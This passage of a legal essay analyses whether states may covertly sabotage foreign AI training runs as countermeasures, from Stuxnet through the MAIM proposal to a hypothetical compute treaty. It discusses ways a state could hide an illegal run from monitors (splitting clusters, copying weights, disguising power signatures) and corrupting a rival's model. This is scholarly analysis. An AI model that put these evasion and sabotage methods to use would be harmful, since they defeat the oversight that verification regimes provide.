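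Even so, suspecting "Westerners" did not give Iran a government to settle with. A country that suspects several states does not know which of them can call off the operation, and a state that does not admit to sabotage can hardly promise to end it. Iran could also have suspected motives that would outlast its compliance, such as weakening its government or gathering intelligence. More importantly, Article 49 concerns the aim of the measure. Stuxnet's designers tried to keep Iran from noticing the sabotage at all, and if they had succeeded completely, Iran would have felt no outside pressure. This suggests that their main aim was to delay the programme rather than to change Iran's mind.

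Covert pressure can therefore induce compliance in principle, but only if the target can work out what is causing the damage, who is responsible and what would end it. Iran could work out none of these for most of the operation, and at best some of them after Stuxnet was discovered.

### Telling the target afterwards

A state can avoid much of this difficulty by explaining itself after it has acted. In *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, a 2020 Hoover Institution essay, Deeks imagines that Russian military intelligence has corrupted voter records in North Carolina and prevented 20,000 people from voting. The United States responds by temporarily disabling a server that carries Russian foreign ministry communications. Deeks accepts that the United States might give no warning, because a warning could let Russia prepare, but writes that it "must somehow make clear" that its act is a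 countermeasure. An official could say beforehand in a speech that the country will respond in this way to election interference, and the government could send Russia a message shortly after the operation.

Deeks's main reason for the message is practical, since a state that does not recognise a countermeasure may treat it as a fresh violation and respond with countermeasures of its own. The target also learns from the message how to end the dispute, so sending it helps induce compliance as well as prevent escalation.

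The message could be private, because Article 52 requires the injured state to notify the responsible state, not the public. A confidential note through an embassy would give the target all the information it needs. The target might publish the note, but the sender would not have to confirm it or describe the method. The note would also leave open the opportunity for a peaceful settlement, as Dias's test requires. A rule that allows surprise and private acknowledgement would therefore meet most legitimate needs for secrecy, and there seems to be little reason for the law to allow more secrecy than that.

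No such message to Iran has come to light, although one could have remained secret. Later notice works well for a short measure but poorly for continuing sabotage. After a single operation, such as Deeks's disabled server, the injured state can give notice the next day and lose little. If the suspected states had notified Iran after the first centrifuge broke, the notice would have ended their campaign. If they had waited until the end, it would have come two or three years late, and Iran would have lost the machines before it could answer the claim or reconsider its position.

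### What the suspected states' silence proves

The United States and Israel may have stayed silent because they doubted their legal case, but their silence is equally consistent with wanting to protect agents and techniques, avoid retaliation or keep negotiations alive. It therefore does not amount to an admission that the operation was unlawful.

For the same reason, Stuxnet does little to establish a right to sabotage without notice. Custom depends on what states accept as law as well as on what they do. The ICJ explained in 1986 that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by invoking an exception, it usually confirms the rule. The suspected states offered no such defence, and the CCDCOE's *Stuxnet (2010)*, an entry in a database of cyber incidents, records no official statement from any state about the operation.

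Other governments' failure to protest against Stuxnet is poor evidence that they thought it lawful or that they did not consider it a use of force. Under the ILC's 2018 conclusions on custom, a failure to react can count as acceptance only where states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Other governments had no official account of Stuxnet and no legal justification to answer.

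Scholars have not settled how public an act must be before it counts towards custom. Aronsson-Storrier notes in *Publicity in International Law-Making* that even the meaning of publicity remains uncertain. Stuxnet is a difficult case because the sabotage is well known but no state has officially acknowledged it. Even if it counts as practice, it does not show what the states responsible believed about the law.

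Perina (2015), in *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, argues that a state that considers its conduct lawful loses some influence over the law by acting covertly, because others then shape the rules. Covert violations may harm a rule less than open ones, since they set no precedent. But Perina also thinks that unacknowledged conduct corrodes the law by raising doubts about whether anyone feels bound by it. A government that wants to copy an operation also may not care whether the original set a legal precedent. Albright and his co-authors similarly warned in 2010 that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American facilities, perhaps with a modified version of Stuxnet.

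A government that conceals its responsibility for a supposed countermeasure makes it harder for the target to challenge the measure, as well as to comply. If the sabotage was unlawful, Iran could take countermeasures against the states responsible. The Arms Control Law blog post *Stuxnet an "Act of Force" Against Iran* (2013) rejects a complete closure of the Strait of Hormuz as disproportionate, but finds a fairly strong case for seizing American and Israeli merchant ships and keeping them and their cargo as reparations. The second suggestion is doubtful, because countermeasures are supposed to be temporary. Iran would also have to identify the right state without an admission from anyone, and would bear the risk of a mistake.

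## Sabotaging an AI training run that breaks no treaty

When Stuxnet reached Natanz, the UN Security Council had already ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. No comparable order limits which AI models a country may train. Some American strategists nevertheless expect governments to sabotage each other's training runs, and argue that such sabotage could count as self-defence.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

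The best-known version of the idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), whose name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed it in 2025. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that fully automated AI research could have each generation of AI design the next, and might pull far ahead of its rivals within months. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it could then build weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The state might also lose control of its own system, endangering everyone. In either case, rivals would fear for their survival and try to disable the project before it was finished.

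A government might first sabotage a training run covertly, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is supposed to give the other side a chance to back down before the next.

The three authors want the target to know what will provoke an attack. In their TIME opinion article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the United States "must make clear" its stance on destabilising projects by rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks about red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage, and suggest fully automated AI research as one. They don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. If talks fail, early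 and limited sabotage would show the rival that it had crossed a line.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, replied that the threat is not credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war. Both sides would watch each other in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr would rather have the two governments formally promise not to pre-empt each other's progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems more resilient.

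The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees with the MAIM proposal that states will not remain passive during a race, but does not agree that its red line would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI research becomes automated gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, and that foreign governments would struggle to monitor the process. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the same doubt about monitoring. MIRI also expects sabotage to cause only delay, because developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version.

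Wildeford, writing with Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions the premise that any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. Delaney also notes that governments already treat cyberattacks as fairly normal, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would be far outside current practice.

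MAIM is also hard to combine with surprise. To be deterred, the target has to know what it must not do, but surprise sabotage fails if the target knows what is coming. A government can partly resolve this by announcing a red line and keeping the date and method secret. But the announcement would not necessarily count as a prior demand, because a red line may forbid something that the law allows.

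### Looking for a breach

Suppose state A learns from its spies that a government laboratory in state B has begun a training run that may produce superintelligence in six weeks. B has not joined any treaty that limits such runs, such as the one *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes. A expects B to hide the computers or speed up the run if warned, so A disrupts the run without notice. To defend this as a countermeasure, A has to name an obligation that B owed to it and had already broken.

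The sabotaging state does not start from a strong legal position. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the ICJ said that international law contains no rules limiting a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. If a state may build as many tanks as it likes, it is hard to see why it could not train an AI model that also has peaceful uses.

Corn and Jensen studied almost this situation, with the United States as A and China as B. In their summary for the Lieber Institute, they conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States, and that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either. The United States therefore lacks the breach it would need for countermeasures.

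A state commits a prohibited intervention when it coerces another state in matters that international law leaves that state free to decide. Training a model at home does not coerce A, even if A feels that it has to spend more on its own AI in response. States have always had to respond to their neighbours' progress. The words "in most cases" allow for projects that involve more than training. If B used an early version of the model to blackmail A's ministers, the blackmail could well be an unlawful intervention. A could then respond to the blackmail, though the training would still be lawful.

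The UN Charter also prohibits threats of force. In 1996 the ICJ considered whether a state makes an unlawful threat merely by possessing nuclear weapons, and answered that this depends on the use of force the state has in mind. By the same reasoning, a training run is not a threat just because its product could become a weapon. But if B's president announced that B would use the finished system to disarm A by force, the announcement itself would be a breach as soon as it was made. A could then take non-forcible countermeasures to make B withdraw the threat, and interrupting the training run on which it depended would be an obvious choice. Governments in such a race are more likely to talk about medicine and economic growth than to make such a threat.

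A's best candidate for an obligation B has breached is the duty not to cause serious cross-border harm, because a state can breach it without hostile intention. A government must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from causing significant damage in other countries. The rule developed largely from disputes over pollution. A could argue that when B trains a system it may be unable to control, it is like running a badly built reactor next to the border.

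This argument covers accidents, but not the case where B keeps control of the system and becomes much stronger than A, because a loss of relative power is not damage under the rule. Even for accidents, B only has to show reasonable care, and states have not agreed on what that means for a training run. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) urges international lawyers to work on regulating AI. Until states agree on a standard, A would have to persuade a court that B's precautions were inadequate, probably without having seen them.

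B would also say that no damage has occurred yet. A could partly answer that some duties connected with this rule apply before any damage occurs. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had violated international law by building a road along a border river without first assessing the environmental risk, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. If a state likewise had to assess the cross-border risks of a dangerous training run, B would be in breach from the day it started the run without an assessment.

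That would extend an environmental rule a long way. If a court accepted it anyway, B's breach would be its failure to carry out an assessment, and A's countermeasure would have to aim at getting B to do one. Pausing the run until B had assessed the risk and consulted its neighbours would fit this aim reasonably well. Destroying the model would not, because B could not get it back by doing the assessment.

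### The claim that pursuing dominance is an act of war

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that those words better describe a bid for total power, that such a bid "can be considered an act of war", and that sabotage can be a proportionate response to it.

"Act of war" has no settled meaning in modern international law. The relevant test is whether A can claim self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. If it can, it doesn't need to rely on the law of countermeasures or follow its rules on notice.

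The argument is most persuasive on timing. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) explains that some governments regard an attack as imminent once the victim's last chance to prevent it is about to pass. A could say that its last chance ends when B's training run finishes, because afterwards A's armed forces may be useless. But this test is about how early a state may act against a coming attack, and A would still have to show that B is going to attack. B may want superintelligence for commercial reasons, or because it is afraid that A will build it first.

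State practice offers little support for such sabotage either. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Legally, that comparison counts against them, because Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear activities in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while B has accepted none on its AI.

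The claim would also justify too much, because both sides in a race are trying to get ahead, so each could accuse the other of an act of war and strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja might reply that they mean only a bid for sole control, not an effort to keep up. But the two can look identical from outside, and B's leaders may not have decided which one they are pursuing.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right that norms will change, but until the law does, their argument is better as an explanation of why A might attack than as a legal defence of the attack.

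### Why urgency cannot replace a breach

Without a breach by B, A's sabotage is not a countermeasure, so A cannot rely on Article 52(2) to excuse the missing notice. This is true even though A would have a good case on the facts for urgency. Its lawyers might say that six weeks left no time for the usual procedure. Notice would have let B hide or accelerate the run, and A could not have undone the result afterwards.

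A could answer that a breach was coming, because B would have used the finished system to attack A's computer networks. Arimatsu and Schmitt state that anticipatory countermeasures are impermissible, and cite the ICJ's Danube judgment. What that judgment says about preparation fits AI training even more closely. Czechoslovakia spent about a year building the works it then used to divert the river. The Court held that the diversion was unlawful but the construction was not, because preparing a wrongful act is not the same as committing it. Even if A is right about B's plans, a training run is at most a preparation, since B can still decide not to attack anyone when the run ends.

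The rule therefore bars countermeasures before the wrong occurs, which is when a state has the strongest practical reason to act, and a victim of superintelligence might have no later chance to act. The case for the rule is that governments are worse at judging what a rival will do than what it has done. They would probably be especially bad at it here, because A would have to predict what a model will be able to do, which even its developers cannot always predict, and then how B's leaders will use it. If every such prediction could justify sabotage, two nervous governments could lawfully attack each other's laboratories at the same time.

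A would have no breach to cite even if its intelligence were right about everything, from the size of the run to the date it would finish.

### An earlier theft or hack

The position changes if B has already wronged A in another way. This is plausible, because rival AI powers have strong reasons to spy on each other. Suppose B's agents copied the weights of A's best model (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves), and B is now using them as the starting point for its own run.

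Whether copying the weights was a breach is disputed. If it was, A may demand that B delete its copies and pay compensation, and may take countermeasures to make B do so. Interrupting the run is closely connected with the wrong, since it stops B from exploiting what it stole. A also has a respectable argument that the countermeasure is urgent. Its right to a remedy loses value as training continues, because deleting the original copies will restore very little once B has turned the stolen weights into a stronger model. From the prior demand, B would learn that A had discovered the theft, but not that A was about to interfere with the run. Article 52(2) could plausibly excuse the missing notice, provided that A only interrupted the run and was ready to let B resume training without the stolen material.

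Now suppose the hack took place four years ago and B copied A's tax records. A countermeasure need not concern the same subject as the breach, so A could in principle disrupt the training run to obtain an apology and compensation. But A wants to stop the run because it is worried about superintelligence, so it would continue the disruption even if B admitted the hack and paid in full. A state that was really taking a countermeasure would stop at that point, so A would be using the tax records as a pretext.

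Proportionality would be a problem too. Hendrycks and Khoja note that leading AI projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Halting such a project is a heavy response to an old theft of records, and A could not use its fear of superintelligence to show that the response was proportionate, since that fear has nothing to do with the theft.

### Whether sabotage needs an excuse

A needs a justification only if its sabotage would otherwise be unlawful. Corn and Jensen (2023), in *"Attacking" Big Data*, argue that some sabotage of AI development would not be unlawful. They consider operations that corrupt or block the data China uses to train its models, and find that no rule prohibits cyber sabotage as such, just as none prohibits espionage as such. In their view, "carefully crafted precision tools" might slow a rival's progress without crossing any legal threshold. They say they are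 not recommending this. If they are right, A could act without a prior breach by the other state and without making a demand or giving notice, and Article 52 would be irrelevant.

One threshold is the ban on force, which blowing up the data centre would cross on anyone's view. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting data is unlikely to cross it. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states regard serious harm to computer systems and data as force if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack, even without physical damage, and he finds this sensible. On that view, an operation that wiped out a model and all its saved versions might count as force. One that set B back three days would not, because B could go back to an earlier version. This ability to recover makes MIRI doubt that sabotage would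 work, but it also makes sabotage easier to defend legally.

The rule against intervention is a bigger problem for A. Corn and Jensen explain that the outcome the saboteur intends, more than the corruption of the data itself, is decisive. The operation may be coercive if A means to dictate B's choices on matters that are B's to decide. Sabotage under MAIM is meant to do this, since its purpose is to make B abandon a policy. An operation meant only to slow B down would be easier to keep outside the rule, but A could then hardly claim that it was trying to induce B to comply with anything, as a countermeasure must. Sabotage that does have that aim is more likely to break the rule, and so to need justifying as a countermeasure.

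The largest disagreement is about sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts governments by how much they think the sovereignty rule protects computers on their territory. France and the African Union, which speaks for 55 states, regard any unauthorised access by another state as a violation. Most Western governments require some effect, such as physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with the work of government. The United Kingdom does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty has yet formed in this field and relies on the ban on intervention. The United States has avoided committing itself.

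The answer for A's sabotage also determines the answer for B's earlier theft of weights:

| View of sovereignty | B copies A's model weights | A corrupts B's training data | A permanently disables B's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Some harmful effect is required | Normally no breach | Disputed | Breach |
| No separate rule of sovereignty | Normally no breach | Normally no breach | Depends on the rules on intervention and force |

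A must judge the theft and the sabotage by the same row of the table. Under the French and African position, the theft gives A a ground for countermeasures, but A's entry into B's network also needs an excuse. Under the British position, A can probably corrupt the data without an excuse, but it has no legal complaint about the theft.

The middle position is harder to apply. Copying weights leaves the original system working normally, so A has suffered no effect of the required kind. Corrupted data may leave a model with a hidden flaw. A supporter of the middle position could say that the model was defective from the start, but Kurosaki points out that nobody may be able to prove this until the flaw appears, perhaps years later. Even stopping B's computers for a week might not qualify, because governments that require an effect disagree on whether a temporary loss of functionality is enough.

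Kurosaki thinks custom is moving towards the strictest position, and that AI may speed this up. The United Kingdom now describes AI computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets", and a US executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to prioritise defending AI systems against cyberattack. Both governments want protection from the kind of intrusion their own legal positions leave largely unregulated. He describes this dilemma convincingly, but his prediction is less certain. As he acknowledges, custom does not form by majority vote, and domestic legislation is not in itself a statement of what international law requires. The countries best able to sabotage a foreign training run also have the most to lose from a strict rule. For now, Corn and Jensen's conclusion is defensible for quiet operations with small effects, although France and the members of the African Union would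 call them unlawful.

### The plea of necessity

If the sabotage is unlawful and B has committed no breach, A can still plead necessity under Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which requires neither an earlier wrong nor notice. A must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community. National security is plainly an essential interest, and the ICJ has said that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. A would struggle to show this, because specialists still disagree about whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, and Arimatsu and Schmitt write that the danger must be objectively likely and not merely possible. A would also have to explain why it could not have used lawful means,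 such as negotiating or refusing to sell B advanced chips, and it could not rely on their being costly or inconvenient. B could reply that its AI programme is an essential interest too. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, which is a serious obstacle for a government that has been racing towards superintelligence itself. A physical attack would be even harder to defend. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts could not agree on whether necessity can ever justify force.

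## Sabotaging a hidden training run that breaks a treaty

No treaty limits the size of AI training runs. If one did, a run by state B that exceeded the limit would itself be the breach state A needs to justify sabotage as a countermeasure. MIRI published a full draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025, but conceded that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Article XII of the draft covers emergency sabotage. Suppose for now that A and B have joined a treaty with the same limits but without that article, so A must rely on the ordinary law of countermeasures.

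### The limits and the first breach

MIRI's draft treaty bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on a computer) and limits further training of models that existed before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP. These limits are low, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A party must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing.

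Within 120 days after the treaty takes effect, each party must also bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where other parties can monitor it. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each party lists its clusters in a register and updates the list every 90 days.

B would therefore breach the treaty well before it finished a run. Keeping 5,000 chips in an undeclared building after the 120 days is a breach, even if the chips are idle. Starting a large run without reporting it is another. A does not have to prove what B wants the model for, because the draft treats unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

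B is also responsible for banned runs by private companies, since each party promises not to permit them anywhere in its jurisdiction. But if a company has hidden its cluster from B's government, A should tell that government, which would then have to halt the run. A could give notice and still protect its rights, so the exception for urgent countermeasures would not apply. The case is harder when B's government is itself hiding the run.

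Under the draft, a party (A) that suspects another (B) may raise its concern with B, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If B's answer does not satisfy A, A can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection. B must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus and at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own site.

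A would probably not violate this dispute procedure by acting first, because under the draft a party "may" raise a concern. But MIRI hoped states would wait, and chose a five-day limit because the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention seemed too long for AI. A would have to explain why it could not wait even five days.

### Hiding the run and speeding it up

Article 52(2) protects both A's rights in the subject of the dispute and its right to take countermeasures. If A warned B that it was about to interrupt the run, B could hide the run, which would threaten A's right to take countermeasures, or speed it up, which would threaten A's rights in the subject of the dispute.

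B can copy the model's files to another site within hours, since even a very large model fits on a few portable drives. It can also close the network connection A planned to use. Moving 10,000 chips takes much longer, but it could make them harder to find. MIRI considers data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably easy too. It is unsure about 1,000 chips and expects real difficulty below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) similarly reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. If B splits one cluster of 10,000 chips into ten, A may lose track of all of them.

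There are also enough untraced chips in the world for such a move. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Hiding closely resembles emptying a bank account before a freeze, because B puts the target of the countermeasure out of A's reach. The comparison holds even though A has other countermeasures left, such as suspending a trade agreement. A depositor who empties one account usually has other interests that the injured state could target, and the Commentary still treats the withdrawal as a reason to act without notice. Copied files are also worse for A than withdrawn money, because B can keep twenty copies of a model in different places at once.

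B might speed up the run by connecting more chips or cancelling the pauses in which its engineers test the model, and so finish while A is still giving notice. That threatens A's right that B not train above the limit. Once the run is over, A can still demand that B delete the model, but it cannot reliably check that B has deleted every copy.

Hiding is the stronger analogy, because Article 52 sets no minimum length of notice. If speed were the only problem, A could notify B, offer talks and interrupt a three-day run an hour later, since the delay would make little difference to the run. But an hour would be enough for B to disconnect the network or copy the files, so even short notice could defeat the measure.

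Notice is meant to give B a chance to reconsider, and A can fairly answer that one hour is too short for that. So the length of the run matters. If a fair exchange takes five days and B needs only three to finish the run, A cannot give proper notice in time.

### How long the run takes

The draft defines the speed of an H100 as 989 trillion operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of this speed, which is called their utilisation. One chip then performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day:

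989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹

At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. B's run finishes within the five days allowed for its reply if it uses more than about 5,900 chips, and within the 36 hours allowed for the acknowledgement if it uses about 19,500.

The number of chip-days depends heavily on the assumed speed. MIRI's notes assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format, FP8, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. The draft counts FP8 operations in full, so the total falls to about 11,700 chip-days. The table compares both cases with further training of an older model, for which the limit is a tenth as high.

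| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation | 10²⁴ FLOP on MIRI's assumptions | 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 2.9 days |
| 5,000 | 5.9 days | 2.3 days | 14 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | 42 minutes |
| Chips needed to finish in 5 days | 5,900 | 2,300 | 590 |

The last column is the most worrying for A. B could start from an existing model and break the limit in under five days with about 600 chips, a cluster that A might never have found.

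B can also create the urgency after A has written. Suppose B starts on 5,000 chips and A raises its concern the same day. The run needs almost six days, so B's reply is due before it ends, and A has just enough time to wait for it. A day later B connects another 5,000 chips. The run now finishes about three and a half days after it began, a day and a half before B's reply is due. If A knows that B has 5,000 spare chips and can connect them, it may treat the smaller cluster as urgent from the start. Suspecting that B owns more chips somewhere would not be enough, because A could say that about any large country.

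Larger clusters usually work less efficiently. If utilisation fell to 30 per cent when B doubled its cluster, a whole run on 10,000 chips would take 3.9 days, which is still too short for the reply. At 20 per cent it would take almost six days. A also has less time if it discovers the run late. If the run is half finished when A raises its concern, about 2,900 chips are enough to complete it within five days. But A cannot plead a lack of time if it caused the delay itself, for example by watching a month-long run on 1,000 chips for three weeks before writing to B.

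Hiding a training run also slows the model's improvement. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied how to recognise training from a building's electricity use. Training alternates between heavy computing and lighter communication about once a second, and this rhythm appears in the power drawn. Only drastic variation in the amount of work in each cycle defeated the paper's detector. In small-scale tests, this disguise raised the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. On 10,000 chips, B would therefore need six to eleven days to match an ordinary run of 10²⁴ FLOP. B would cross the legal limit as soon as it would without the disguise, but with a weaker model.

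The larger weakness in A's case is that 10²⁴ FLOP is a legal limit and probably not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. MIRI set it low as a precaution, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times as much for a model it released to the public. If superintelligence needed 10²⁶ FLOP, B would have to run 10,000 chips for 293 days, and A would have plenty of time for letters, talks and an inspection.

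A could reply that Article 52(2) protects its rights, and that the treaty gives it a right to have B stay below 10²⁴ FLOP. It could add that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today. The reply establishes that A has a right to preserve, but proportionality still depends on how serious the injury is. Crossing the limit with a model no better than those already on the market would justify a brief interruption at most.

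### What A could do to the run

A could choose among four kinds of measure:

| Measure | What B gets back afterwards | Effect on a run on B's own chips | Fit with Article 52(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping chip sales or rented computing | Everything | None within days | Good only if B rents its chips from A |
| Interrupting the run | Chips, files and all saved work | Stops it for as long as the interruption lasts | Best |
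| Corrupting the model | Chips, and the model if a clean copy survives | Wastes some or all of the run | Poor |
| Destroying the chips | Nothing | Ends it at that site | None, because it is force |

Stopping chip sales is the mildest measure and the easiest to reverse, but it is nearly useless against a run that ends on Thursday, because B already has the chips. A also does not need surprise to stop sales. The draft requires parties to announce transfers of AI chips 14 days ahead and get them approved, so B could not rush an order through after a warning.

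If B is instead training its model on rented computing, through a front company in a data centre on A's territory, A can order the data centre's owner to suspend the job and save its current state. This is almost the same as a bank freeze, because A acts through a company under its own authority, B loses nothing permanently, and a warning would let B copy its files out. A data centre on A's territory would be a strange place to hide a secret government project, but a private developer working for B might try it.

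A could impose something close to a freeze abroad if the chips had a remote switch. The draft allows for devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips when it cannot verify what they are doing. MIRI thinks secure versions of these devices could take two to five years to develop. B would also choose older chips for a hidden site, and as a council member it could veto an order to disable its chips.

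If the run is on B's own chips, the mildest effective measure left to A is to interrupt it. A might stop the software that assigns work to the chips or block the connections between them. Cutting power to the building would be cruder, because a hospital may depend on the same substation. Such an interruption holds the run where it is, much like the temporary stay orders in the Commentary, and B can resume from its last saved version if it turns out to have been in the right.

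A might prefer to corrupt the model, for instance by altering its parameters so that it fails later. But a countermeasure is supposed to make B perform its obligation, which here is to delete a model trained in breach of the treaty. A therefore can't justify corruption just by arguing that B would have to delete the model anyway and so loses nothing it was entitled to. Corruption, like Stuxnet, also works best unnoticed, and B would feel no pressure to comply if it didn't know about the sabotage. B might also use the damaged, unpredictable model, which would work against the treaty's aim of safety.

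According to Dias, a state must prefer reversible measures but need not pick the most reversible one. A can therefore choose between stopping the software and blocking the connections, but it cannot choose corruption if either of these would have held the run long enough. If neither would, the words "as far as possible" in Article 49 give A some room to argue for corruption as a countermeasure. Even then, it would be hard to describe corruption as an urgent measure that preserves anything except A's advantage.

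Once the interruption has stopped the run and B knows that someone has found the site, A's case for acting without notice weakens quickly. If A then wants to do something harsher, such as wiping the saved versions of the model, it has to give notice and offer talks first, unless it can show that B is about to move those versions or restart the run.

### How much delay sabotage buys

If A interrupts the run, B loses the work since its last saved version and the time its engineers need to find and repair the fault. B might restart within hours. Even if A wiped out the whole run, B could repeat it in about three days on 10,000 chips, or in a month on 1,000. Corruption can do more damage if B discovers it only after training, because B may then have to search for the fault and train the model again. As long as B keeps its chips and its knowledge, though, A delays B by roughly the length of a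 run plus the time needed for repairs.

Physical attacks on a national scale would gain more time, but perhaps less than their severity suggests. In quantitative modelling of strikes on American and Chinese computing, the delay is roughly one to five years. Even sustained strikes delay superintelligence by no more than three years if they come in the last year before it would arrive. Destroying 90 per cent of a country's AI chips once has little lasting effect, because factories keep producing new and better ones. Attacks on those factories delay progress for longer if they come early, but much less once the necessary chips are in place. A government could also make up for much of the loss by giving all surviving chips to its leading developer.

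These figures are for an open race in which the victim replaces its chips as fast as it can. Under a treaty that tracks every new chip from the factory, replacements would be much harder for B to get, so the delay could be longer. The modelling also covers whole countries, so it gives little idea of what A would gain by destroying a single hidden site.

An interruption gains A only a little time, which fits the legal purpose of an urgent countermeasure better than it serves a strategist's aims. A needs five days for B's reply, one day for access to the site, and however long the council takes to order an inspection. An interruption of a week or two would cover this period and preserve A's right. A government that wants a delay of several years is trying to cripple its rival's programme, which may be understandable but has little to do with keeping a dispute open until someone can settle it.

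B may repair the fault overnight and continue the run. A could then interrupt it again, and would have a stronger case than before, because B would have shown that it will use any time it has to finish the run. A still could not go straight from a failed interruption to an explosion.

### A demand that reveals the detection

A still has to make a demand before it sabotages the run. If the demand names the site, B learns that A has found it and can start copying files the same evening. Including the site in a list of ten wouldn't prevent this, because B knows which of the ten it is hiding.

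If A instead reports the site to the treaty's own officials, B may soon read the report. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so B will see the report if it is one of those two. A smaller country in B's position would not have this automatic access.

A standing demand solves more of the problem here than in most disputes. Each time the parties update their registers, A could call on all of them to declare every remaining cluster and halt every unreported run. B would know exactly what the demand required of it, because it knows what it left out of the register. It would also have had a chance to respond, and would have done so by filing a false register.

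In January, A can call on B to declare a cluster that B is already hiding, but it cannot call on B to stop a run that begins in February. An earlier protest counts only if the breach continues or recurs, so A's demand covers the hidden cluster more clearly than the new run, unless B has conducted unreported runs before. A would therefore do better to base its countermeasure on the undeclared cluster. It could interrupt the run, but would have to end the interruption once B declared the site, admitted inspectors and stopped any banned training.

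### When the intelligence is wrong

A bears the risk of a mistake, and the consequences depend on the kind of mistake.

The building may contain no AI chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. MIRI notes that aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, and suggests that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted one into a secret data centre. B could also try to avoid the electricity grid, since some naval reactors produce enough power for a site of this size. A would then have less evidence and be more likely to make a mistake.

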